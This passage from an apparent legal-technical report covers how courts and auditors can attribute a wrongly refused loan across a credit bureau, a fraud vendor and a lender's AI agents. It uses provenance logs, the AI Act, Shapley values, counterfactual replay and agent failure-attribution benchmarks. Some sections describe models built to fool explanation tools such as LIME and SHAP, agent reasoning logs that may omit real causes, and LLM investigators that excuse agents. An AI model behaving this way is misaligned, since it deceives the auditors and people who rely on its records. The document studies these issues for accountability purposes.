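The lender never checked whether the debt belonged to the applicant. If a check would have found both errors, the sum would have been 70, and the missing check is a but-for cause of the refusal even though neither error is. If a check would have found only the mistaken flag, the sum would have been 55, and the missing check made no difference to the refusal.

But countless people failed to check the applicant's file. Halpern discusses a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom forgets to treat the patient assigned to him. The other 99 do not treat the patient either, and a model that includes all the doctors would make them all causes. Halpern solves this by adding a ranking of what is normal, so that only departures from normal practice count. Because doctors normally treat only their own patients, only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause.

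He also acknowledges that a modeller can rule out almost any cause by choosing a convenient ranking. Legislation can supply the norm instead, by counting an omission as a cause only if a law, a contract or the organisation's own written procedure required the missing step. The lender's failure would then be a cause if its procedures called for a check of flagged applicants. But this rule would also reward lenders that promise no checks, unless the law requires some.

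#### Human approval

Suppose a loan officer has to confirm every refusal and always follows the sum. If the officer had approved this application, the applicant would have received the loan, so the confirmation is a but-for cause. The same is true of any final step that can stop a decision, whether or not the person taking it thought about the case. If the statute required only one cause to be named, the bureau and the vendor could both name the officer's confirmation.

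Older legal doctrine might support them. In Halpern's example, Anne negligently spills petrol. She is still a cause of the fire if Bob then carelessly drops a cigarette into it, but if he throws the cigarette in maliciously, his deliberate act displaces hers. An officer who refuses a loan without knowing about either error acts deliberately in some sense, but is closer to the careless Bob.

Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the officer's confirmation is a cause. The two errors together are also a cause, because correcting both errors raises the sum to 70 and leads the officer to approve. The lender can report both causes, along with what the officer could see and whether the officer had the authority to depart from the sum.

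## Recording a decision across organisations

Any test for causation works only if someone knows what each company did. Finding that correcting both errors would have led to approval requires the bureau's score, the vendor's flag, the lender's formula and the threshold of 60, all as they stood on the day of the refusal, along with whatever the bureau and the vendor relied on. No company in the example holds all of this. A legislator who wants a system-level causal attribution must therefore require companies to store a trace of each decision before anyone asks for an explanation. A trace is the record of the inputs, outputs, versions and human actions that led to one decision.

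### Where the decision is made

A company can keep extensive logs without recording the decision itself. The decision is easier to find if we distinguish the model, the policy and the intervention. The model turns data into an estimate, such as the bureau's score. The policy is the rule that turns estimates into a choice, here the lender's formula and threshold. The intervention is what then happens to the person, here the refusal.

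The bureau's log of its model would be the same whatever threshold the lender used. The vendor also has a policy. Suppose its software compares the applicant's bank account number with a list of accounts used in fraud, and raises a flag if the number differs from one on the list by no more than two digits. Someone at the vendor chose that limit, but the lender receives only a yes or no, so the result of that choice looks to the lender like a fact about the applicant.

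Some policies never appear in software. For example, a manager may tell loan officers by email to stop overriding refusals of flagged applicants. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) note in *Decision Provenance* that technical tools cannot capture things like employees' intentions, so someone has to enter them by hand.

### What each organisation has to keep

Singh and colleagues suggest recording who supplied and received data, how each party processed them, how it had configured its systems and what its staff did. A causal attribution needs somewhat more, because someone must be able to rerun each step with different data. Every organisation in the decision chain would have to keep:

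- A shared case identifier. The lender creates it and sends it with each request, and the bureau and the vendor store it with their answers. Without it, an investigator has to match records by name and time, which is how strangers' debts end up in the wrong files.
- The inputs it actually used, with the source of each. The current contents of the applicant's file are no substitute, because the bureau may have changed them since.
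- Its outputs, including a note of any step that did not run. A lender that refuses flagged applicants without requesting a score should record that it made no request. Otherwise nobody can tell an unused score from a lost one.
- The version of each model and set of rules.
- Thresholds and other settings, such as the lender's 60 and the vendor's two digits.
- Timestamps. If the bureau corrected a file at 10:05 and the lender decided at 10:02, the correction came too late to matter.
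- Human actions, including who reviewed the case, what they could see, whether they had the authority to depart from the result and whether they did.
- Enough state to rerun the step. This means the model itself and everything it consulted, such as the credit file and the fraud list as they stood that day.

The last item, the person's file as it stood at the time of the decision, is probably the hardest to supply. Keeping old models takes fairly little storage, since one copy serves every decision made with that version. Snapshots of people's files take more space and are more intrusive, but the bureau can reconstruct an earlier version of a file if it logs each change instead of overwriting the old data.

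### Provenance records and a trace of the loan

Computer scientists call this kind of history provenance. The most widely recognised format for it is PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data or a thing. An entity can be a credit file or a score. Dublin Core, a metadata organisation, describes an activity as something that occurs over a period of time and acts upon or with entities. An agent is responsible for an activity or an entity, and may be a company.

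A small set of relations connects them. Scoring *used* the credit file, the score *was generated by* scoring, the score *was derived from* the file, and the score *was attributed to* the bureau. Another relation covers delegation, such as when the vendor runs its check on the lender's behalf.

Researchers have mostly used provenance to make scientific results reproducible. Singh and colleagues proposed using it for accountability, under the name decision provenance. It covers the whole pipeline across organisations, from design choices and inputs to the decision itself and its later effects. They compare it to tracking goods through a supply chain. They set out a research agenda but did not test the idea on a working pipeline.

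A trace for the refused loan could look like this. It uses the same numbers as before and adds details of how the errors arose.

| Entry | Time | Organisation and step | Inputs and sources | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 12 January, 02:10 | Bureau: record matching, version 7 | Debt D-88 from a collection agency (debtor born 1971); file F-305 (same name, born 1988) | D-88 added to F-305 |
| L1 | 3 September, 10:00 | Lender: application | Applicant's form: income 2,500 euros, account ending 4471 | Case L-2041 |
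| B2 | 3 September, 10:01 | Bureau: scoring model, version 12 | Request for L-2041; F-305, including D-88 | Score of 30 |
| V1 | 3 September, 10:01 | Vendor: fraud check, version 5, up to two digits may differ | Account ending 4471 from L-2041; fraud list entry ending 4417 | Flag |
| L2 | 3 September, 10:02 | Lender: formula, version 3, threshold 60 | 25 income points from L1; score from B2; flag from V1 | Sum of 35, refusal |
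| L3 | 3 September, 10:03 | Lender: letter, no human review | Result of L2 | Refusal sent |

An investigator reads the record backwards from the refusal. The refusal came from the sum of 35, which depended partly on the score of 30. That score came from file F-305, which contains debt D-88, and entry B1 shows that the debtor's year of birth differs from the applicant's. The sum also depended on the flag, and entry V1 shows that the two account numbers differ. The bureau can now rerun version 12 without D-88 and get a score of 45, the vendor can withdraw the flag, and the lender can rerun version 3 of its formula and get 45 + 25 = 70.

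Entry B1 has no case number, because the bureau attached the debt almost eight months before the application. A search for L-2041 would find every entry except B1, which contains the bureau's error. The investigator can find B1 only through the identifiers of the file and the debt, so a shared case number is necessary but not enough.

Differing birth years in the trace don't prove that the debt is someone else's, since either record could contain a typing error. A mistake can also leave no mismatch. If the collection agency had sent the debt with the applicant's year of birth on it, B1 would look normal, and she could discover the error only by asking the agency for the original contract. This is a good reason to record the source of every input, even when the input looks normal.

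Companies can collect such entries in two ways, which Singh and colleagues call disclosed and observed provenance. With disclosed provenance, programmers add recording code to an application, so it captures only what they thought to record. With observed provenance, the operating system or platform records the data flowing between applications, however they are designed. This misses less, but the records are enormous and complicated, and they don't cover what happens outside the platform. The lender, the bureau and the vendor would probably need both kinds, plus an agreement on how to connect their records.

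### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act contains record-keeping rules that might seem to supply much of this. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows them as they now stand:

| Article | Who | What | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the system's design | The system must be able to log events automatically | Throughout the system's lifetime |
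| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs "under their control" | A period suited to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs "under their control" | The same |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |

Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law include the logs in the records they must already keep under that law.

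All these duties cover only high-risk systems, so they start on the postponed date of 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The exemption for older systems applies here too, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 12 leaves the content of the logs largely open. They must record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Explaining a decision to the affected person is not among these purposes. The Act lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified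 the result. This list shows that the legislature was able to specify what to log, and it is much closer to a trace than anything the Act requires for credit.

As with Article 86, the AI Act's logging rules could cover only one of the three systems in the loan example, the bureau's model, and only if it counts as AI. The Act therefore does not require a log of the step where the lender applied its policy and refused the loan.

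The time limit is a problem even for the bureau. If its record matching counts as part of the AI system, and it keeps those logs for exactly six months, it may delete entry B1 on 12 July, over seven weeks before the applicant applies. Court cases last far longer than six months. The man in the first SCHUFA case received his letter in October 2023 and was still litigating three years later. The ten-year rule helps little here because it covers technical documentation, which would show an authority how the bureau's system works in general but not how it handled this application.

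These articles also do not require organisations to link their records. The bureau does not have to store the lender's case number, and the lender does not have to record which version of the bureau's model produced a score. Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and assistance the provider needs, but a fraud vendor that sends its flag directly to the lender supplies nothing to the bureau's system. Article 21(2) gives authorities, but not the applicant, access to a provider's logs on a reasoned request. The applicant would have to rely on the GDPR to obtain any personal data in them.

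Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk. The codes in its first paragraph concern the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, including Article 12's requirement that systems be able to log events. They do not cover the duties to keep those logs, which are in Section 3. A vendor could therefore sign up to such a code, build a system that can log events, and still delete the logs every night.

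### The state of the logging standards

Two technical standards in preparation could fill some of these gaps. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI logging in general, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and ties it to Article 12. If the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers.

Neither standard was final when Smith (2026) reviewed them on 5 June in *Two standards, one architecture*. The international text had just reached its final draft, and the European one had gone out for comment in late May. The European standards bodies plan to publish both in mid-2027, which would leave companies about six months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

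The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as being able to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The bureau's model would pass, because version 12 was the right version and it was scoring credit. Its logs could fully satisfy this definition without showing that the model had scored someone else's debt.

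Other parts of the draft are more useful. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so a log could record that an identity check was missing. The draft also bases how long companies must keep logs on the possible harm. If the harm is irreversible, they must keep them "until the harm can be identified and attributed". A refused loan may not count as irreversible harm, because the lender can still approve it later, but a legislator could apply the same idea to every contestable decision.

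The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the triggers for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Many of them are problems, such as software errors, unusual inputs, attacks and a decline in the model's fit to its data. The stranger's debt would set off none of these because it is ordinary. User requests and their outcomes are also triggers, which should at least capture the lender's query and the score of 30.

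ISO/IEC provide a model data structure only as an example in an annex, so two companies could both comply and still produce incompatible records. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and logging adds cost and can slow the system down. Both are reasons to keep the compulsory list short and revise it regularly. They are weaker reasons to leave out case numbers, sources and versions, because these are obviously useful before the system runs.

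### Decisions made by agents

The chain so far has been fixed, with the lender always asking the same bureau and the same vendor. An agent built on a language model may instead receive only a goal, such as "assess this application", and choose the steps itself. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang et al., 2026) describes agents that select tools, delegate tasks to other agents, recover from failures and adapt as they go. Such agents weaken the case for disclosed provenance, which works best when programmers know the pipeline beforehand.

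Suppose the lender's agent searches the web and finds an article about the bankruptcy of someone with the applicant's name. It saves a note, "possible insolvency". A week later, a second agent reads the note and recommends refusal. A trace would need several kinds of entry that the original loan did not:

- For each tool call, the exact request and everything the tool returned. A link to the article is not enough, because the publisher may change or remove it.
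- For memory, the text the agent read and the earlier run that produced it. Otherwise the note looks like a fact with no source.
- For messages between agents, the sender, recipient and content, and the authority the sender delegated.
- For each agent, the model version, its instructions, the available tools and the settings that control randomness.

Common protocols make some of this easier to capture. The Model Context Protocol connects language models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent connects agents to one another. A company could record every message at these connections. But Beheshti and colleagues point out that the protocols do not by themselves provide rules for delegation or evidence of compliance. They also find no established practice for versioning agents or for detecting changes in their behaviour after a model update. They propose a provenance graph for agents, along with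 audit logs that run from an agent's reasoning to its actions. Their paper is a manifesto calling for research, and they do not test whether such logs would work.

An agent's logged reasoning is text that the model generated, and it may omit something that influenced the result. The log is useful as proof of what the agent wrote, but an investigator should not treat it as a causal explanation.

Agents are also hard to rerun because language models' output varies, and a company that accesses a model over the internet may not control which version it uses. Even with identical settings, small numerical differences between computers can change a word and then everything after it. The lender can partly solve this by storing each intermediate result. An investigator could then run the second agent many times on the saved application, with and without the insolvency note. If it recommends refusal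 in 90 of 100 runs with the note and 10 of 100 without it, the note clearly mattered, even though no run reproduces the original word for word.

### How records fail

The most likely failure is a missing link between records. To save a fee, the lender may reuse a score it bought two weeks earlier for another application, so the new case number never reaches the bureau. The lender can fix this by also storing the number of the original request. Links also break when organisations keep records for different periods. If the lender keeps its records for five years, the bureau for two and the vendor for six months, the complete trace lasts only six months.

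Overwriting a model causes a less obvious problem. If the bureau has replaced version 12 with version 13, which gives the applicant's correct file a lower score of 33, the investigator removes both errors, gets 33 + 25 = 58, and concludes that the lender would have refused her anyway. With version 12, the sum is 70. This matters in practice for the Dresden court, which still has to examine scores from 2023 while SCHUFA is replacing the model that produced them.

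A complete trace may also be false. Each company writes its own log and could be harmed by what it records. After a complaint, for example, the bureau could alter entry B1 so that the years of birth agree. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this incentive problem but add that a company that did nothing wrong has a reason to keep good evidence. Tamper-evident logs can reveal later changes but cannot show that an entry was true when the company wrote it.

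A simpler protection is to record each exchange at both ends. The bureau logs that it sent 30, and the lender logs that it received 30. If only one of them changes the number, the logs will no longer match. This works for everything that passes between companies, but steps inside one company have no second record to check against. For entry B1, the only possible second record is the collection agency's copy of the debt.

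### The privacy cost

A good trace also contains detailed personal information. The lender in the example currently knows the applicant's income, a score and a flag. If it stored the joined trace for every applicant, it would also hold their debts and any grounds for suspecting them of fraud, although most will never ask for an explanation. A thief or a curious employee could then find all of this in one place.

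The trace also contains other people's data. Entry B1 includes a stranger's debt and year of birth, and V1 includes part of an account number from a fraud list. Giving the applicant the unedited trace would reveal the stranger's finances to her. She usually needs only to be told that the debt belongs to someone with a different year of birth, while a regulator or court can inspect the unedited trace.

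Article 5 of the GDPR requires controllers to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose (data minimisation) and to keep them in identifiable form no longer than necessary. These limits do not forbid traces, because what is necessary depends on the purpose. But a vendor that stores every input in case somebody asks about it has a weak justification. It would have a much stronger one if a statute named explanation as a purpose and specified which records to keep and for how long.

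The right to correction creates a more awkward conflict. The applicant wants the bureau to delete the debt from her file at once, but D-88 is her best evidence. The bureau should correct the file it uses for scoring and keep a restricted copy of what it used on 3 September. Article 18 of the GDPR lets her demand that a company keep data it no longer needs if she needs them for a legal claim. But she has to ask before the data are deleted, and she may not yet know that the bureau is involved.

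Much of the loss of privacy comes from joining the records, and the companies can wait to do that until someone contests the decision. Singh and colleagues expect companies to store provenance separately, because of its volume and sensitivity, and suggest queries that run across the separate stores. Each company in the example would keep its own entries under the case number and store names and addresses apart from them. If the applicant asked the lender for an explanation, the lender would send the case number to the bureau and the vendor, and both would suspend deletion of her records, including older entries such as B1.

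If the organisations store their records separately, each must still keep its part until the time for a challenge has passed. The lender could delete the records of approved applicants sooner, since few of them will complain, but an auditor looking for discrimination could then not compare refused applicants with approved ones.

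## Computing the attribution and checking it

Even if the lender, the bureau and the vendor have all kept the records described above, someone still has to use them to state what each company contributed. How far a court can trust that statement depends mainly on the kind of decision chain. A fixed scoring pipeline runs the same steps for every applicant, so an expert can rerun it with different data and get an exact result. An open-ended agent chooses its own steps and may choose different ones when rerun. Current methods for assigning responsibility among agents are wrong too often for a court to rely on them alone.

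### Passing shares back through a chain of models

In 2022, Hugh Chen, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed a method for fixed pipelines in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*. They designed it for models owned by separate institutions, as is often the case in finance. Each company explains its own model and passes a number back to the company that supplied its input, so no company has to share its model.

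A feature attribution divides the difference between two results, so the companies first need a comparison customer. Suppose this customer has a bureau score of 50, an income of 3,000 euros (30 points) and no fraud flag, for a sum of 80. The applicant's sum is 35, which leaves a difference of 45 points to divide.

1. The lender compares the inputs to its formula. The applicant lost 20 points on the bureau score, 5 on income and 20 on the flag.
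2. The lender sends −20 to the bureau and −20 to the vendor.
3. The bureau compares the two credit files using its own model. The stranger's debt explains 15 points of the gap and the applicant's shorter credit history explains 5, so the bureau assigns three quarters of the lender's −20 to the debt and one quarter to the history.
4. The vendor assigns its −20 to the similar account number on its fraud list.

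The final list contains −15 for the debt, −5 for credit history, −5 for income and −20 for the account number, for a total of −45. The proportions in step 3 matter when the lender doesn't count bureau points one for one. If it counted each point twice, it would send the bureau −40, and the bureau would report −30 for the debt and −10 for credit history.

This list shows the applicant both errors, which none of the three companies could do alone. But it explains the sum, not the refusal, so she can't tell from it that she must correct both errors. It also depends heavily on the comparison customer. If that customer's score were also 30, the lender would find no difference and send zero to the bureau. The debt would disappear from the list, although the applicant still lost 15 points because of it. The most useful comparison is with her own correct record, but that requires finding the errors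 first.

### What feature attributions cannot establish

Even for a single model, feature attributions can vary from one run to the next. LIME, a widely used method, makes random changes to a person's data, runs the model on each altered version and fits a simple formula to the results. Different random changes can produce a different formula. Companies can also exploit this procedure. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model that discriminates by race can be built to detect the altered data and apply a harmless rule to it. The explanation then leaves out race, even though the model still discriminates against real applicants.

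In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) compared ten explanation methods with what they think the Act demands. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness to the model and stability, and weighted the properties separately for each provision. For Article 86, SHAP scored highest, with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which looks for a short rule sufficient to determine the result, got 0.68. Applying the same formula to LIME's scores gives 0.40.

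These figures may help a company choose a method, but they are not evidence that any particular explanation is right. Sovrano and colleagues used ChatGPT to propose the initial scores, then revised every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that a high score does not prove legal compliance. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the 1-to-5 scores, which also depend on judgement.

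Their reading of Article 86 matters more for a decision chain than the ranking does. They do not think the article requires completeness, which means covering everything in the model's rationale. Their criteria also apply to one model at a time, so an explanation of the bureau's model could fully meet them all while listing the stranger's debt as a valid reason.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* proves a more basic limit on what counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can show when their explanations conflict with common sense. For example, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chance of approval. Even if common sense is right, the conflict only proves that the model makes at least one error among people similar to the applicant. Most models make such errors, so the decision about her may still be correct.

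The paper then discusses what evidence would justify overturning a decision. One option is to train the model many times, varying technical choices that are equally defensible. If 70 of 100 versions refuse the applicant and 30 approve her, the estimated chance that a randomly chosen version gets her case wrong is at least 30%. This result assumes that her data are correct, so it doesn't apply to the stranger's debt. A simpler theorem covers wrong data. If the lender's rule is sound, and the applicant proves that her true data would have led to approval under it, the refusal was a mistake. She doesn't need a feature attribution to prove this, but someone has to rerun the rule on the corrected data.

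### Rerunning the decision

Counterfactual replay means rerunning a recorded decision with something changed. For the refused loan, an auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Rerun every step with the recorded data and the same versions, and check that the result is again a sum of 35 and a refusal.
2. Replace one suspect value with the correct one, for example by removing the flag, and rerun everything that comes after it.
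3. Do the same for each other suspected error and for every combination of them.
4. Report the smallest sets of corrections that lead to approval.

For the loan, the auditor would report a single set containing both errors. The companies can keep their models private because each reruns its own step and passes on only the result.

Some reruns need steps that never took place. The second lender described earlier refuses flagged applicants without asking for a score. Without the flag, that lender would have asked for one, so when the auditor removes the flag, the bureau has to calculate the score it would have sent that day.

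The number of combinations doubles with each suspected error, so ten errors require 1,024 runs and twenty require just over a million. A formula like the lender's can easily be run that many times. Knowing which errors to suspect is harder, because replay can only test corrections that someone has thought of. The auditor has to find possible errors by checking the records against outside facts, such as the name on the original debt contract.

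Two experts who rerun a fixed scoring pipeline with the same data will get the same answer. They can then disagree only about which data are correct or which alternative is fair, and courts routinely decide factual questions like these. Attribution for these pipelines is therefore largely tractable, provided that the companies kept the right files and versions.

### Why agents are harder

In *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026), Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, mostly from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation, argue that explaining each component of an agent system does not explain failures that arise from how the components interact. They point out that the explanations come in forms that cannot be combined, such as highlighted pixels for an image model, weighted words for a language model and a list of actions for a tool. An error can also cause a failure several steps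 later. A misreading at the first step may limit the reasoning at the third, influence the choice of tool at the fifth and cause a failure only at the eighth.

The lender's two agents from the previous section illustrate the problem. The explanation for the first would be that it saved the note "possible insolvency" because the name in a bankruptcy article matched the applicant's. The explanation for the second would be that it recommended refusal because of the note. Both would be accurate, but neither would show that the second agent had treated the first agent's guess as fact.

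Zhu and colleagues also reject Shapley values for such systems, because the calculation needs a result for every subset of components, and a system without the component that reads its input produces no meaningful result. They are right about deleting components, but an auditor can instead replace a component's output with a corrected one, as in the loan calculation, and the system will still run. Their paper reports no experiments, and the evidence on how well anyone can find the cause of an agent failure comes from other work.

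### Asking a language model to read the log

The method that takes the least work is to give a language model the log of a failed run and ask which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When, built from failures in 127 multi-agent systems. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it has 184 logs, and human experts settled the right answers over several rounds. A mistake counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the right answer.

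Zhang and colleagues tried giving the model the whole log at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly halving it to locate the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for naming the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because an agent may act many times in one run, and a model that picks the wrong action by the right agent still gets credit. A court would need the step, since a company cannot defend itself against the claim that it did something wrong at some unspecified point.

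Results have improved considerably. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, October 2026) tested eight methods on 1,228 failed runs. The paper's own method, also called BLADE, focuses on the points where one agent uses information from another. In one example, a program correctly calculates that Braintree and Honolulu are the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ends up in the final answer. Tracing the information to its source would lead to the program, even though its calculation was correct.

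BLADE works in three stages. A decision model called Jev first estimates which earlier steps each step depended on. It then examines up to two of the most likely sources for each step and judges whether the agent used them faithfully, introduced an error, passed an error on, or repaired one. Finally, it rereads the entire log with these findings and chooses the decisive step, which may be one the second stage did not flag.

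| Failed runs | Origin of the failure | BLADE, right agent | BLADE, right step | Whole log at once, right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system (58 runs) | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% | 24.1% |
| Who&When, generated systems (126 runs) | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One (811 runs) | Planted | 84.0% | 80.9% | 78.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 59.2% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
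| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 65.4% | 65.4% | 54.3% |

BLADE had the best or joint best step accuracy in all five groups. On the 184 original Who&When logs, its accuracy works out to about 64% for the agent and 47% for the step. Much of the progress since 2025 may come from the underlying model, because simply showing Jev the whole log gets within a few points of BLADE in most groups. Guo and colleagues rebuilt the seven rival methods on Jev, and one of them could no longer check hypotheses by running tools, so the comparison may understate what some of the originals can do.

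The hand-built system in the first row is also Magentic-One, so the table compares natural and planted failures of the same kind of system. BLADE found 80.9% of the planted errors but only 31.0% of the natural ones. Its intermediate reports that an agent had introduced an error identified the decisive step in 59.5% of cases with planted errors in Magentic-One, but in only 11.9% of cases in Who&When. A court that accepted such a report about a natural failure as proof of the decisive mistake would usually be wrong.

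Better records and tools improve attribution. *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a 2026 benchmark, includes the inputs and context each agent received as well as its outputs, and full traces improved accuracy by up to 76.5% over partial ones. *Verifying the Verifiers* let a model investigate failures by executing code and running tests. The best version came close to human agreement, with a kappa of 0.833 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to a defect in the task and produced plausible defences of the agent. A lender that used such a model to investigate its own agents would get a report biased in their favour.

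Some failures may have no single correct attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides 289 expert-labelled examples that allow for several perspectives on the same failure. Who&When allows only one per failure, which excludes overdetermined cases like the refused loan.

### Audita's signed record and graded responsibility

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system of the same name that is meant to avoid both blaming a single culprit and relying on an untrustworthy log. It is designed for groups of agents and robots whose vendors, operators and insurers may blame one another after an accident.

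Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. At regular intervals, a recorder seals the latest messages with a mathematical fingerprint that all the parties hold, so they can detect any later change or deletion. After a harmful outcome, Audita traces the citations back and discards every command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to what is left. Finally, it reruns the events without each supposed cause to confirm that the harm would not have happened, or would have been less likely.

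Audita grades each cause by Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1/2 for each error in the loan. At the second lender, which never requested a score, Audita would discard the debt at the outset and give the flag a responsibility of 1.

Audita reports causation separately from duty, breach and harm. It can therefore report that a company broke a rule without affecting the outcome, or affected the outcome without breaking a rule. Du and Chen intend the result as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a division of legal liability.

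#### The tests

In the first test, language-model agents solved school mathematics problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. Du and Chen planted errors in three sets of 480 cases, which led to 145 failures. In 138 of these, a solver and the aggregator shared responsibility, because the aggregator would have stopped the solver's error if it had performed its duty.

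They measured responsibility error, the total gap between the reported and the true degrees of responsibility:

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

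The reduction from 0.589 to 0.170 is more than threefold, but the measure favours Audita. Du and Chen defined true responsibility in terms of duties and the Halpern-Pearl approach, as Audita does, so a method that names one culprit was bound to do badly. Without its duty rules, Audita did no better than removing one step at a time. Shapley values came fairly close to the full system and outperformed it with the smallest of the three language models tested, which counts against the view that they are useless for systems of this kind.

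The second test, CulpaBench, has over 1,000 simulated incidents based on the structure of 42 real robot accidents. Audita's error was zero on all of them. The correct answers also came from exact reruns of the simulation, so this shows that the program does what its definition requires, but it is weaker evidence of how well the program would work on real accidents.

CulpaBench's results for the rival methods are more informative. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, the language models blamed someone in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 accidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had issued the required stop command. The language models blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the prompt's list of candidates included the party who should have issued the command. A method that always blames someone is dangerous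 in court, particularly if the company running it writes the list of candidates.

Signing the records also protected the analysis from forged entries. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the records, Audita's analysis identified an innocent party as responsible in all 450 trials. With signed records, the forgeries failed verification and the result did not change. Deleted entries made the result less precise, but Audita reported who had written each missing entry.

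#### What an auditor cannot certify

Du and Chen prove that no auditing standard based only on records can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm. This holds wherever an agent can follow all its rules and still make an honest mistake.

Suppose the bureau's rules require only a matching name before it attaches a debt to a file. An auditor can prove from the records that the bureau followed its rules and that the debt lowered the applicant's score by 15 points. But to establish that the match was wrong, the auditor has to find out whose debt it is, which the bureau failed to do.

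Who is found at fault also depends on which rules count as duties. When Du and Chen changed the duties but left the causal facts alone, the party found culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Anyone who attributes fault therefore has to state the standard they used, and legislators have to set the duties themselves if they don't want companies to choose convenient ones.

Audita's advantage depends on being able to rerun events. On the Who&When logs, which cannot be rerun, a reduced version identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, slightly below the 41% to 51% that the same language model achieved by reading the log. If an agent cannot be rerun exactly, Audita requires repeated runs and can give only a statistical estimate. It also cannot account for anything outside the recorded channel, such as a phone call between two managers.

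### Explaining an agent from its trace

An attribution of 1/2 means little to most applicants. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns an agent's log into an explanation for ordinary users. The system first splits the task into separate requirements. At each step, a language model records whether the agent treated a requirement as settled and points to the evidence for this in the log. Ordinary software rejects any claim whose reference to the log is invalid, then labels mismatches between the agent's behaviour and the evidence. A language model then writes the explanation using only the checked report.

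For the lender's agent, one requirement would be that the bankrupt person in the article is the applicant. The first agent saved its note without checking this, and the second treated it as fact. The report would label this requirement "ungrounded", so the applicant would know what to dispute.

Vineis and colleagues ran the system on 548 traces of agents answering questions. For 32 of the traces, a person independently wrote a reference report. The system's reports matched 81.6% of the reference on average, compared with 6.1% when the same language model filled in the same form in one go. Any discrepancy in an entry made the whole entry wrong, which partly explains why the second figure is so low. For one of the three kinds of agent, the system's reports matched only 64.4%.

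A language model proved unreliable at grading the explanations. People gave a positive overall rating to 22% of the explanations that a model had written directly from the log, while the grading model gave one to 83%. Regulators who want to check explanations in bulk should therefore have people grade a sample first.

The reports cover only what the log contains. Vineis and colleagues do not try to establish whether the agent's answer was correct or calculate what would have happened otherwise. Such an explanation can direct an auditor to the insolvency note, but the auditor still has to rerun the second agent without the note.

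### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor who receives a finished attribution should first replay the decision unchanged. If the lender's system doesn't return 35 and a refusal, a file or version is wrong, and reruns with corrected data prove nothing. If the replay matches, the auditor can test the central claim about which corrections lead to approval.

For an agent, the auditor has to run each version many times and report a margin of error. In the earlier example, removing the insolvency note cut refusals by 80 percentage points over 100 runs of each version, with a 95% margin of roughly 8 points either way. With 10 runs of each version and the same proportions, the margin would be about 26 points. With a wide margin, the auditor may still be able to establish that the note mattered, but not how much.

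The auditor can also plant errors in a test copy of the system and see whether the company's method finds them. A good set of tests would include a fictional applicant with a wrong debt, one with a wrong flag, one with both, one whose wrong debt never reached the decision, and one with no errors. The error-free case is essential because language models readily blamed someone for pure accidents.

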